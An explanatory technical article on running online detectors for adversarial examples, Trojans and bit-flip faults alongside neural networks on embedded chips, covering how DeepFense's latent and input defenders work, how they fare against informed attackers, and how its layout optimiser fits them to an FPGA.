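# Fitting online defences of neural networks to embedded hardware

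## Why a detector competes with the network it protects

An online defence is software or circuitry that checks a neural network, called the protected model, while it processes inputs. Its detector labels an input, or the network's state, as normal or suspicious. On a server, an operator can add machines to run the detector, but this is rarely possible on a camera, a vehicle or a battery-powered sensor. On these devices, the detector shares a chip, memory and battery with the protected model, and it has to finish while the result still matters. Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021) note that security and reliability threats to machine learning get worse on such small devices, where the limits on computing are tightest.

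### The network and the chip

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. Sze, Chen and colleagues write this as $y_j = f\left(\sum_i W_{ij} x_i + b\right)$ in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), where the $x_i$ are the inputs, the $W_{ij}$ are the weights, $b$ is the constant and $f$ is the non-linear function. The results $y_j$, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer. Deep networks have from five to more than a thousand layers. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Training sets the weights, and inference runs the trained network on new inputs.

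Almost all of this work is multiplying and adding, which takes far less energy than fetching the numbers from memory. In an older, 45-nanometre manufacturing process, a 32-bit addition takes 0.9 picojoules, according to *Hardware and Software Optimizations for Accelerating Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A read from SRAM, the fast memory on the chip, takes 5.5 times as much energy, and a read from DRAM, the larger and slower memory beside the chip, takes 711 times as much. A detector can therefore do several hundred additions on a number already on the chip with the energy needed to fetch one number from DRAM.

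Loading a network's weights can also take longer than the arithmetic done with them. *Deployment Paradigm Framework*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning systems, gives the example of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 25.6 million weights, running on the neural network processor of a top-end phone. With each weight stored in 8 bits, the arithmetic for one image takes about 0.12 milliseconds and loading the weights takes about 0.26, so the multipliers are idle for more than half the time. A detector that works on activations already on the chip could run in that idle time, adding little delay. But if the detector is a second network of the same size, another 26 MB of weights must pass through the same channel, which roughly doubles the time per image however many multipliers the chip has.

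How much room there is depends on the platform, and the detectors in the literature run on four kinds.

A microcontroller is a complete small computer on one chip. The textbook chapter's example is the ESP32-CAM, a ten-dollar camera board with 520 KB of memory that draws between 0.05 and 1.2 watts. Another common microcontroller, the STM32F746, has 320 KB. The course slides *Machine Learning Systems* compare that with MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, which needs 1.7 MB even at 8 bits. To fit on the STM32F746, the protected model would have to shrink about fivefold, even without a detector.

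An embedded GPU puts a graphics processor with hundreds of small cores or more beside an ordinary processor, on a board that can be as small as a credit card. The two processors share memory, typically a few gigabytes, and the board typically draws about 5 to 15 watts. The online guide *Edge AI* gives the Jetson Orin Nano as an example.

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits a designer can reconfigure after manufacture. Besides general-purpose logic, it contains DSP slices, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, and block RAM, which is fast memory in small pieces spread across the chip. A small FPGA has a couple of hundred DSP slices and around half a megabyte of block RAM, and draws a few watts; large ones have many times more of everything. When Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues put detectors on several FPGAs for *DeepFense* (2018), an early co-designed defence, DSP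 slices and block RAM ran short.

A dedicated accelerator has circuits designed for neural networks and fixed at manufacture, which gives it more speed per watt but less flexibility. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) simulates a baseline design with 1.5 MB of on-chip memory and a 20-by-20 grid of multiply-and-add units running at 250 MHz. Embedded accelerators generally draw from tens of milliwatts to a few watts. A phone's accelerator shares a total of 3 to 5 watts with the rest of the phone, which slows down above that level to avoid overheating.

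### What the detectors look for

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Gan and colleagues give the usual formal definition: the model classifies $x$ correctly, $x'$ is close to $x$, and the model assigns $x'$ to a different class. The standard example is a sticker on a stop sign that makes a classifier report a yield sign. Sensor noise or image compression can occasionally have the same effect accidentally, and Gan and colleagues count these cases as attacks too.

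A Trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that an attacker hides in a model during training or by editing the weights afterwards. The model works normally until a trigger appears in the input, such as a small pattern in one corner of the image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the Trojan because the test images lack the trigger.

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the model's training data, and it can occur without an attacker. A classifier trained on daytime pictures will still produce a highest-scoring class for a picture taken in fog at night, and the score may be high.

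The remaining threat changes the weights in memory rather than the input. A single wrong bit can change a weight greatly, since in the usual 8-bit format, flipping the leading bit of 5 turns it into −123. Hardware faults cause such flips, and attackers can cause them deliberately, for instance by accessing neighbouring rows of DRAM so rapidly that the stored charge leaks.

These threats put different demands on a chip. Adversarial examples, triggers and unfamiliar inputs arrive with the data, so a detector has to check every input. A flipped bit stays flipped, so a detector can check the weights on a separate schedule. *Holistic Algorithm and System Co-Optimization for Trustworthy and Platform-Aware Deep Learning* (Javaheripi, 2023) describes separate detectors, each with its own hardware design, for adversarial examples, Trojans and bit flips. The bit-flip detector computes a short signature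 from the weights and compares it with the clean model's signature. It covers only the layers most exposed to such attacks. Protecting a device from all of these threats would require room for several detectors at once, and most papers allow for only one.

### Measuring a detector, and the attacker it faces

Most detectors give each input a suspicion score, and the device treats the input as bad if its score is above a threshold the designer picks. The true positive rate is the share of bad inputs that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that do.

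A detector might score four adversarial images at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five normal images at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches three of the four adversarial images and flags one of the five normal ones, so the true positive rate is 75% and the false positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four adversarial images but flags two normal ones, which raises the false positive rate to 40%. Raising it to 0.75 flags no normal images but catches only two of the four adversarial ones.

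Plotting a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, summarises the detector's performance in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. In the example, the bad image scores higher in 17 of the 20 such pairs, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

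AUC is convenient for comparing papers but somewhat misleading for choosing a device. A device runs at one threshold, usually one with few false alarms, while AUC also averages over thresholds nobody would use. In the example, the AUC is 0.85, but a user who tolerates no false alarms on these images catches only half the attacks. Attacks are also far rarer in service than in test sets, so the false positive rate matters more than it appears to.

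All these figures depend on what the attacker knows. Gan and colleagues separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the protected model's internals and may, for example, prepare adversarial examples on a substitute model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also uses knowledge of the defence to build an input that fools the model while keeping the detector's score low. Adaptive attacks are the most demanding case for the two kinds of detector that deal with hostile inputs, because an attacker can buy a mass-produced camera and take its detector apart.

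Papers define "black-box" differently, so two tables with that label may report results against attackers of quite different strength. Rouhani and colleagues use the term for an attacker who is unaware of the defence. In their main detection experiments, that attacker knows everything about the protected model, which makes the attack white-box but non-adaptive in Gan and colleagues' terms.

### Where the detector sits in time

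Suppose a protected model has four layers, L1 to L4, that each take 5 milliseconds, and a detector needs 8 milliseconds of work per input. The designer can run the detector after inference, in parallel with it, or overlapped with it layer by layer. Time runs left to right, and D marks the detector's work.

```
After inference    | L1  | L2  | L3  | L4  | D D D D |

In parallel        | L1  | L2  | L3  | L4  |
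                   | D D D D |

Layer by layer     | L1  | L2  | L3  | L4  |
                         | D   | D   | D   | D |
```

Latency is the time from an input's arrival to its checked result, and throughput is the number of inputs the device handles per second.

| Placement | Latency | Relative latency | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 20 ms | 1.00 | 50 per second |
| After inference, on the same circuits | 28 ms | 1.40 | about 36 per second |
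| In parallel, on separate circuits | 20 ms | 1.00 | 50 per second |
| Layer by layer, on separate circuits | 22 ms | 1.10 | 50 per second |

Running the detector after the model is simplest, and some algorithms require it. One version of Ptolemy starts from the predicted class and traces backwards through the layers, so it cannot begin until the prediction exists. If the detector has its own circuits, the protected model can start on the next image while the detector finishes the last one. Throughput then returns to 50 images per second, but each result still takes 28 milliseconds. A camera that delivers 40 images a second leaves 25 milliseconds for each, so a detector that shares the model's circuits would fall steadily behind.

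In the table, a parallel detector adds no delay because it has its own multipliers and finishes before the protected model does. Without spare multipliers, the detector and the model share one set, and the total returns to about 28 milliseconds. Spare multipliers may not be enough if the detector has many weights of its own, because both jobs then wait for the same DRAM, as in the ResNet-50 case. Some parallel detectors also need the model's prediction for their last step. DeepFense compares each input with what is typical of the predicted class, so most of its work can run alongside inference, but the final comparison has to wait for the label.

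In the layer-by-layer arrangement, the detector examines the activations of L1 while the accelerator computes L2, and so on. Only the check on the last layer, which takes 2 milliseconds here, adds to the latency. The detector reads the activations while they are still on the chip, which avoids the high overhead of fetching them from DRAM. However, the detection algorithm has to work from the first layer forwards, before the model's output is available.

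Overlapping detection with inference can hide the detector's latency, but it doesn't save energy, because the detector still performs the same operations. Gan and colleagues make this point about their own layer-by-layer version, noting that the energy overhead can remain significant. Separate detector circuits also leak a little power whenever the device is on. The battery can therefore run down noticeably sooner even at a relative latency of 1.00, so a paper that reports only latency leaves out the detector's energy use.

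A designer must also choose between gated operation, in which the device withholds the model's output until the detector has cleared it, and passive operation, in which the device releases the output at once and raises an alarm later if the detector flags it. If the detector runs after inference, a gated device acts at 28 milliseconds, while a passive one acts at 20 and may raise an alarm 8 milliseconds later. A car at 20 metres per second covers 16 centimetres in that time, which is often tolerable, but some actions, such as unlocking a door, are hard to take back. Passive operation removes the detector's delay from the output but does not restore lost throughput or save energy.

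The two modes also fail differently. A false alarm in a gated system suppresses a correct output, so the defence itself causes harm if that output was an order to brake. In a passive system, a false alarm produces a spurious warning. DeepFense discards inputs that its detectors find suspicious, and Gan and colleagues likewise intend Ptolemy to let an application reject wrong results, so the gated latency is the relevant one for both. Passive checking gives up less protection against flipped bits, because the device can reload clean weights when it finds the damage, although outputs in the meantime may be wrong.

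### Layouts and co-design

Once a designer has settled these questions, they still have to divide up the hardware. Suppose an FPGA has 200 DSP slices and the protected model uses 120. The designer could give the remaining 80 to one detector, or give 40 each to two detectors, each the same size as the single one, which would check two different layers but take about twice as long. The designer could also take 40 slices from the protected model and accept slower inference. Each option is a different defence layout, meaning the number, type and position of the detectors and the hardware each one gets. The number of possible layouts grows quickly with the number of layers, so some researchers leave the choice to a program.

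Co-design adjusts the detection algorithm as well as the hardware. The most accurate form of Ptolemy's algorithm, for example, stores and sorts a large number of intermediate products. A simpler form compares each product with a fixed threshold and stores one bit, so the hardware needs only a small comparator next to each multiplier. The simpler algorithm would gain much less without these comparators, which the original algorithm could not use.

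In *Systemization of Knowledge* (2023), Zhang, Hussain and colleagues reviewed defences against adversarial examples, poisoned models and injected faults, and concluded that co-designed defences outperform those that rely on software alone. The conclusion is plausible, but it comes from people with a stake in it. Two of the survey's five authors, Mojan Javaheripi and Farinaz Koushanfar, also worked on DeepFense. The survey cites four more systems that both worked on: CuRTAIL, which continues the DeepFense approach, CLEANN, which detects Trojans, and HASHTAG and AccHashtag, which detect injected faults. A third author, Huili Chen, worked with them on *Unified Architectural Support for Secure and Robust Deep Learning* (2020). The survey also cites rival designs from other groups, including Ptolemy and DNNGuard, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small. Still, its conclusion deserves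 less weight than an outside comparison would, because it comes from people who build co-designed defences.

Part of the finding is also nearly guaranteed, because a detection algorithm should run faster and use less energy on circuits made for it than on a general-purpose processor. It is harder to show that the detector still catches as many attacks after its designers have trimmed it to fit, which requires measuring rival detectors on the same chip against the same attacks. Gan and colleagues come closest when they compare Ptolemy with DeepFense on one simulated accelerator, but Ptolemy is their own system, and they took DeepFense's accuracy from published results.

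## How DeepFense detects adversarial examples

DeepFense checks each image with two kinds of detector, which Rouhani and colleagues call "defenders". Latent defenders check the activations at a layer inside the network, and the input defender checks the pixels. Both kinds compare the image with a statistical description of normal data and flag it if the match is poor.

### Regions that normal data rarely reaches

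The activations of a layer are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit. In its simplest test, DeepFense protects a model with 500 units in its second-to-last layer. The model is trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Cutting each of the 500 axes in half would divide the space into about 10<sup>150</sup> cells, and almost none of them would contain a training image.

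Training constrains the model's answers only where there is data. In *Safe Machine Learning and Defeating Adversarial Attacks*, Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues (2018) give the example of two classes that a single variable separates. When a second, irrelevant variable is added, many boundaries classify the training points perfectly, but some are less robust to noise than others. An attacker can change the irrelevant variable until the input crosses the boundary in a region with hardly any training examples. Rouhani and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial examples generally lie in such regions. If so, a detector needs only a good description of normal data and could catch attacks that nobody has invented yet.

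They tested this on a small MNIST classifier. They averaged the activations for each digit to get a centre per class, then measured how far each image's activations lay from the centre of its predicted class. The adversarial images came from the Fast Gradient Sign attack (FGS), which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the model's loss. These images tended to lie farther from the centres than normal ones, as the hypothesis predicts, but the two groups overlapped, so a simple threshold on the distance would have raised many false alarms. FGS also isn't designed to keep activations near a class centre, so the test gives little evidence about attacks that are.

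### Building a latent defender

A latent defender is a copy of the protected model, retrained so that its classes overlap less. The designer first copies the whole network, including its weights, and chooses a layer to check, called the checkpoint. The designer then inserts a step at the checkpoint that divides the activation vector by its length. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). This puts all activation vectors at the checkpoint on a sphere of radius 1, which partly removes the effect of overfitting to particular training images.

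The designer then retrains the copy on normal data, at a tenth of the original learning rate. Retraining minimises the usual classification loss plus an extra term:

$$\gamma\left[\|C^{y^*}-f(x)\|_2^2-\sum_{i\neq y^*}\|C^i-f(x)\|_2^2+\sum_i\left(\|C^i\|_2-1\right)^2\right]$$

Here $f(x)$ denotes the normalised activations for image $x$, $y^*$ is the image's correct class and $C^i$ is the centre of class $i$. The constant $\gamma$ scales the extra term, and Rouhani and colleagues set it to 0.01. Training adjusts the centres as well as the network's weights.

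The three parts of the bracket do different jobs:

- $\|C^{y^*}-f(x)\|_2^2$ is the squared distance from the image to the centre of its own class. Minimising it pulls each class into a tight cluster.
- $-\sum_{i\neq y^*}\|C^i-f(x)\|_2^2$ has a minus sign, so training pushes the image away from the centres of all the other classes.
- $\sum_i(\|C^i\|_2-1)^2$ penalises any centre whose length differs from 1. Without it, training could keep lowering the loss by moving the centres off towards infinity.

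Suppose there are two classes, with centres (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an image of the first class has activations (0.6, 0.8). Their squared distance is 0.8 from the first centre and 0.4 from the second, so the bracket equals 0.8 − 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. If training moves the activations to (0.8, 0.6), the two distances swap and the bracket falls to −0.4.

After retraining, the designer fits a Gaussian mixture with one bell-shaped cloud of points per class, each with its own mean and covariance. The defender flags images that lie too far from the centre, and the user sets that limit with the security parameter, a percentage from 0 to 100. *CuRTAIL*, a December 2017 draft of the same method by Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, explains that a security parameter of 10% leaves 10% of the normal training images outside the boundary. DeepFense finds the radius around each centre that produces the chosen percentage.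 MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so a security parameter of 1% leaves about 60 of them outside. A higher security parameter shrinks the radius, which catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

Suppose the protected model reads an altered 8 as a 3. The defender processes the same image, and DeepFense compresses the resulting activations with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most. For MNIST, this leaves 10 numbers. DeepFense then measures the distance from the compressed activations to the defender's centre for 3. If the distance is 0.7 and the threshold for 3s is 0.4, the defender flags the image.

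This works only if an attack on the protected model doesn't transfer to the retrained copy. Retraining has rearranged the copy's activations, so a change that makes the protected model read an 8 as a 3 won't necessarily bring the image near the copy's centre for 3. Rouhani and colleagues found that examples made for the protected model did not generally transfer to the retrained copies. However, an attacker who has the copy's weights can search for a change that fools both networks.

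The method also adds a lot of computation. Each latent defender has the same structure as the protected model, so it needs roughly as much. Even the smallest arrangement in the CuRTAIL draft, with one latent defender and one input defender, takes twice as long as the protected model alone if everything runs in sequence.

### Training further defenders

To make an informed attacker's search harder, DeepFense can place several latent defenders at the same layer and train each one to cover the weaknesses of the one before. For each training image $x$, the designer computes

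$$\eta=\frac{\partial\,\|C^{y^*}-f(x)\|_2^2}{\partial x}$$

using the existing defender. This gradient gives the change in pixels that most quickly moves the image away from its correct centre. The designer adds $\eta$ to the image, clips the pixels to the valid range and trains the next defender on the result. The new defender therefore learns to place images near the correct centre when the previous defender would place them far from it. The process then repeats, with each new defender trained on images that the latest one handles badly.

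Rouhani and colleagues call the resulting defenders negatively correlated, meaning that an image that misleads one should look highly suspicious to another. An attacker then has to satisfy conflicting demands, which should require a larger change to the image.

The DeepFense paper also calls the training unsupervised because it uses no adversarial examples. The term is accurate for a single defender but less so for the later ones, which train on something close to adversarial examples, aimed at the previous defender instead of the protected model. Adding $\eta$ to an image is much like an FGS attack, since both follow the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels.

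### The input defender

An attacker could still try to move an image's activations all the way to the centre of another class. This would probably require a larger change to the pixels, which the input defender is designed to catch.

It uses a separate dictionary for each class. A dictionary is a collection of small patterns that, in combination, can approximately rebuild patches of images from that class. In the CuRTAIL experiments, each dictionary has 225 patterns, and the patches are 7 by 7 pixels for MNIST. The designer learns the dictionary $D^i$ for class $i$ by solving

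$$\min_{D^i}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|Z^i-D^iV^i\|_2^2+\beta\|V^i\|_1\quad\text{with every column of }D^i\text{ of length 1}$$

Each column of $Z^i$ is a patch from a training image of class $i$, and each column of $D^i$ is a pattern. The matrix $V^i$ gives the amount of each pattern in each patch. The first term measures the error in rebuilding the patches. The second penalises large or numerous entries in $V^i$, so each patch uses only a few patterns. The parameter $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

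When an image arrives, the input defender takes the dictionary for the class that the protected model predicted. It then rebuilds each patch by orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeats three steps:

1. Find the pattern that best matches the part of the patch not yet explained, called the residual.
2. Recalculate the amounts of all the patterns chosen so far, to make the total error as small as possible.
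3. Subtract the rebuilt patch from the original to get the new residual.

Rouhani (2018) points out in *Succinct and Assured Machine Learning* that the procedure never picks the same pattern twice, because the residual is orthogonal to the patterns already chosen.

Suppose a patch of three pixels has brightness values (3, 4, 1) on a scale from 0 to 10, and the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each pattern's match score is the sum of its pixel-by-pixel products with the patch, so the scores are 3, 5 and 1. The procedure picks the highest-scoring pattern, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and multiplies it by its score of 5. This rebuilds the patch as (3, 4, 0) and leaves a residual of (0, 0, 1). If each patch may use only one pattern, the mean squared error is 1/3.

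Now suppose an attacker changes the patch to (4, 3, 2). The best match is still (0.6, 0.8, 0), this time scaled by 4.8, but the mean squared error rises to about 2.

The defender converts the error into a peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}(\text{MAX})-10\log_{10}(\text{MSE})$$

Here MAX is the highest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. A higher PSNR means a better reconstruction. The original patch has a PSNR of 24.8 decibels and the altered one 17.0, so a threshold of 20 would separate them. In practice, the input defender calculates the PSNR of the whole image. DeepFense sets the threshold for each class from the PSNRs of normal images, again using the security parameter.

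On MNIST, Rouhani and colleagues found that the input defender helped mainly when FGS changed pixels by more than about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a latent defender could catch much smaller changes. DeepFense's FGS tests on MNIST change pixels by at most 0.2, to keep the changes hard for a person to notice. The input defender probably adds little against attacks that small.

### Combining the defenders' decisions

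Each defender produces a decision $d_n$, which is 1 if it flags the image and 0 if it does not. DeepFense combines the decisions with a noisy-OR rule:

$$P(\text{adversarial})=1-\prod_{n=1}^{N}(1-P_n)^{d_n}$$

$P_n$ is the probability that an image is adversarial if defender $n$ flags it. To estimate it, the designer runs the defender on normal training images and on adversarial images from several attacks, then divides the number of flagged images that are adversarial by the total number flagged. This step uses adversarial examples, although training each defender does not. DeepFense raises an alarm if the combined probability is at least 0.5.

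Suppose defender A flags 900 adversarial images and 100 normal ones, so its $P_n$ is 0.9. Defender B flags 400 adversarial and 600 normal images, for a $P_n$ of 0.4, and defender C flags 300 and 700, for a $P_n$ of 0.3. If only B flags a new image, the result is 0.4 and there is no alarm. If B and C both flag it, the result is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.58, which raises an alarm. If only A flags it, the result is 0.9, which also raises an alarm.

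In practice, most defenders are probably like A. A defender that flags 46% of adversarial images and 6.9% of normal ones has a $P_n$ of 0.87 if the two sets are the same size. One flag from such a defender triggers the alarm, however many others judge the input clean. The rule then works like a plain OR, so adding defenders can only increase the number of false alarms. The estimate of $P_n$ also depends on the proportion of adversarial images. If one input in 1,000 were adversarial, fewer than 1% of the same defender's flags would be correct.

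### Tests with an attacker unaware of the defenders

DeepFense's main detection curves cover MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures of ten kinds of object). The attacker is unaware of the defenders for all three datasets, so the curves don't show how well DeepFense detects adaptive attacks.

AUC generally rises with the number of defenders. On SVHN, for instance, it goes from 0.76 with one defender to 0.96 with eight. In their article on safe machine learning, Rouhani and colleagues also give AUCs for latent defenders at the second-to-last layer, in what they call a black-box setting:

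| Attack | MNIST, 16 defenders | CIFAR-10, 16 defenders | ImageNet, 1 defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGS | 0.996 | 0.911 | 0.881 |
| BIM, which repeats FGS in smaller steps | 0.994 | 0.907 | 0.820 |
| JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels | 0.995 | 0.966 | not tested |
| DeepFool, which searches for a small change | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.908 |
| Carlini and Wagner, a stronger search of that kind | 0.989 | 0.929 | 0.907 |

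The DeepFense evaluation used only one defender on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because the network and the attacks needed so much computation. This is a bad sign for a method meant for small devices. The lower scores on CIFAR-10 are consistent with the hypothesis that larger input spaces leave more unexplored room, but also with the simpler explanation that the task is harder. Gan and colleagues later reported lower accuracy for DeepFense than for Ptolemy on CIFAR-10.

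The false positive rates are less impressive than these AUCs. The CuRTAIL draft reports them for one latent defender and one input defender. On CIFAR-10, the pair flagged 8.1% of normal images when catching 90% of FGS images, 21.1% when catching 95%, and 62.9% when catching 98%. On MNIST, the pair caught 95% of Carlini and Wagner images while flagging 4.2% of normal ones.

Some of the adversarial images that DeepFense misses are ambiguous. On MNIST, these are mostly 5s that the model classifies as 3s and 4s that it classifies as 9s, and a person might misread some of them too. Rouhani argues that these are ordinary errors near the boundary between classes, and that a better definition of adversarial examples would separate them from malicious ones. The argument has some merit, but if an attacker altered a digit and the device misclassified it as a result, the attack still worked. Excluding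 such cases would improve the score without making the device safer.

### The test with an informed attacker

In the harder test, an attacker who knows the protected model and its defenders runs an adaptive version of the Carlini and Wagner attack on MNIST. Defence success is the share of attacks that fail.

| Latent defenders | Defence success, security parameter 1% | False positives, 1% | Defence success, security parameter 5% | False positives, 5% |
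|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 2.9% | 46% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 53% | 4.4% | 63% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 64% | 6.1% | 69% | 16.2% |
| 8 | 65% | 7.8% | 81% | 21.9% |
| 16 | 66% | 8.4% | 84% | 27.6% |

One defender stops fewer than half the attacks at either setting. The CuRTAIL pair caught 95% on the same dataset, with a similar false positive rate, when the attacker did not know about it. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different networks and the test with the informed attacker left out the input defender, but the attacker's knowledge probably explains most of the gap.

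Rouhani and colleagues left out the input defender because the attack depends on calculating how a small change in a pixel affects a defender's output. The attacker cannot do this directly for the input defender, which is not differentiable. They add that the input defender would easily detect heavily altered images. The full system might therefore do better than the table suggests, but this experiment doesn't show how much better, or how many extra false alarms it would raise.

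With 16 defenders at 5%, the attack still succeeds 16% of the time, and the system flags more than a quarter of normal digits. At that rate, a camera that checks 30 images a second would raise about eight false alarms every second. The false positive rate exceeds the security parameter in every case, even with one defender, because the parameter describes the training images, and unseen images fit the clusters less well.

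If all 16 defenders had the first one's false positive rate of 6.9% and made their mistakes independently, about 68% of normal images would receive at least one flag. The measured figure is 27.6%, which suggests that the defenders mostly flag the same unusual images.

The defenders also force the attacker to make larger changes. At 5%, successful attacks needed 1.09 times as much distortion with one defender as with no defence, 1.63 times as much with eight, and 1.57 times as much with 16. Going from eight defenders to 16 therefore did not make attacks harder by this measure.

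Three rival defences did much worse, stopping 0% to 1% of attacks. The DeepFense paper calls these attacks white-box, but the article on safe machine learning calls them grey-box, meaning that the attacker knew the defence's design but not its weights. If the article is right, the rivals failed against a weaker attacker, which makes DeepFense look better still. But neither paper gives the rivals' false positive rates, and a defence that flags a quarter of normal images has an obvious advantage in catching attacks over one that flags very few.

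MNIST is also among the easiest datasets in common use, and these results provide little evidence of how the method would cope with an informed attacker on road signs or faces. A later journal version, *CuRTAIL* (2020), reports adaptive white-box tests and evaluates the method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as well as MNIST.

A designer with limited hardware can raise the security parameter instead of adding defenders, but this produces more false positives. In the table, four defenders with a security parameter of 1% stop 64% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 6.1%. Two defenders at 5% stop 63% with half the computation, but their false positive rate is 11.2%. Going from four defenders to 16 at 1% quadruples the computation and stops only another 2% of attacks.

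## How DeepFense chooses a layout for a given chip

Each latent defender needs about as much computation as the protected model, so the number a device can run depends on its chip and on how much delay is acceptable. In DeepFense, a program that Rouhani and colleagues call the customization unit calculates this number. It runs offline, once for each combination of network and chip, and outputs a defence layout that specifies the number of defenders and whether they run in parallel or one after another.

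### Inputs and profiling

The designer gives the program a description of the defenders in the format used by Caffe, a deep learning framework. The description lists the layers and the sizes of their inputs and outputs. The designer also sets limits on detection time, the number of DSP slices and the amount of block RAM. These limits should cover only what the defenders may use.

Turning a network into an FPGA circuit can take hours, so building every candidate layout to see whether it fits would be impractical. Rouhani and colleagues instead measured the speed and resource use of the common building blocks of neural networks, and the program uses these measurements to estimate what a whole defender would need. The CuRTAIL draft describes a similar tool for ordinary processors and GPUs and reports that profiling takes 10 to 100 milliseconds per platform.

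### The optimisation problem

The program looks for the best number of latent defenders, $N_{def}$, and the best number of processing units in each, $N_{PU}$. A processing unit is a group of multipliers that computes part of a layer. Rouhani and colleagues write the problem as

$$\max_{N_{PU},\,N_{def}}\ DL_{robustness}$$

subject to

$$T_{def}^{max}\le T_u$$

$$N_{def}\times N_{PU}\times DSP_{PU}\le R_u$$

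$$N_{PU}\times\left[\max_i\,size(W^i)+\max_i\left(|X^i|+|X^{i+1}|\right)\right]\le M_u$$

The user's limits are on the right: $T_u$ for time, $R_u$ for DSP slices and $M_u$ for block RAM. The left-hand sides work as follows:

- $T_{def}^{max}$ is the longest time the defenders need. Giving each defender more processing units shortens it.
- $DSP_{PU}$ is the number of DSP slices in one processing unit, so the product is the total number of slices in all the defenders.
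- The square bracket is the memory for one processing unit. $size(W^i)$ is the number of weights in layer $i$, and $|X^i|$ is the number of activations that enter it. DRAM holds all the weights, and the chip copies them into block RAM as it needs them. The bracket therefore leaves room for the layer with the most weights, plus the largest combination of one layer's inputs and outputs.

When the time limit is tight, each defender needs many processing units, so the chip has enough slices for only a few defenders. A looser limit allows more defenders because each can run more slowly on fewer units.

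To solve the problem, the program tries every possible value of $N_{PU}$. For each value, it finds the best $N_{def}$ with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard set of equations that hold at the best point of a constrained problem. If the defenders run in parallel, $N_{def}$ appears only in the limit on DSP slices, and the conditions become

$$\frac{\partial\,DL_{robustness}}{\partial N_{def}}=\lambda\,N_{PU}\,DSP_{PU},\qquad \lambda\left(R_u-N_{def}\,N_{PU}\,DSP_{PU}\right)=0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

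Here $\lambda$ is the robustness that one more DSP slice would add. If another defender always helps, the left side of the first equation is positive, so $\lambda$ is positive too. The bracket in the second equation must then be zero, which means that the defenders use every available slice:

$$N_{def}=\frac{R_u}{N_{PU}\,DSP_{PU}}$$

For parallel defenders, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker step amounts to a single division. The result is rarely a whole number, so the program rounds it down. It then compares the results for all values of $N_{PU}$ that meet the time and memory limits and keeps the best.

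### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the defenders may use 220 DSP slices and each processing unit takes 5. A defender with one unit needs 8 milliseconds per image, and the time is inversely proportional to the number of units. Assume for now that there is plenty of block RAM.

| Units per defender | Time per image | Slices per defender | Parallel defenders that fit |
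|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 ms | 5 | 44 |
| 2 | 4 ms | 10 | 22 |
| 4 | 2 ms | 20 | 11 |
| 8 | 1 ms | 40 | 5 |
| 16 | 0.5 ms | 80 | 2 |

With a limit of 1 millisecond, each defender needs at least 8 units, or 40 slices. Five defenders fit in the 220 available slices, leaving 20 idle. With a limit of 2 milliseconds, each defender needs only 4 units, or 20 slices, so 11 defenders use all 220.

The designer could also use all 220 slices to build one large circuit with 44 units and run the defenders on it one at a time. Each defender would take 8/44 milliseconds, or about 0.18, so the circuit could run five in 1 millisecond and 11 in 2, the same numbers as before. The choice between parallel and sequential operation matters only because real circuits don't speed up in exact proportion to their size.

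Trying every value of $N_{PU}$, the number of processing units, is sensible partly because layers divide unevenly among the units, so speed changes in steps that calculus handles badly. In the MNIST network, one layer has 50 output channels. If each unit computes one channel at a time, anywhere from 17 to 24 units finish the layer in three rounds, while 25 finish it in two. But the number of units is the same for every layer, so 25 units would leave five idle on the earlier layer with 20 channels. Rouhani plots this exhaustive search for MNIST and SVHN on the smaller of the two FPGAs in the DeepFense tests.

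### The fixed cost of the dictionary

The optimisation leaves out the input defender, because its cost does not depend on $N_{def}$ or $N_{PU}$. Rouhani and colleagues estimate its computation time as

$$\beta\,n\,(kl+k^2)$$

where $n$ is the number of values in the input, $l$ is the number of patterns in the dictionary and $k$ is the number of patterns the circuit may use to rebuild the input. The constant $\beta$ is the number of clock cycles per arithmetic operation, which depends on the hardware. The $kl$ term arises because the circuit compares the input with all $l$ patterns in each of $k$ rounds. The circuit also has to compare each newly chosen pattern with the ones it chose earlier, which produces the $k^2$ term.

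CuRTAIL's settings for MNIST are 49 pixels per patch and 225 patterns. With a limit of five patterns per patch, the formula gives 49 × (1,125 + 25) = 56,350 operations per patch, or about 900,000 for the 16 patches in an image. At DeepFense's clock speed of 150 MHz, a circuit that performed one operation per cycle would take 6 milliseconds per image, so the circuit has to perform many operations at once to keep up with a fast protected model.

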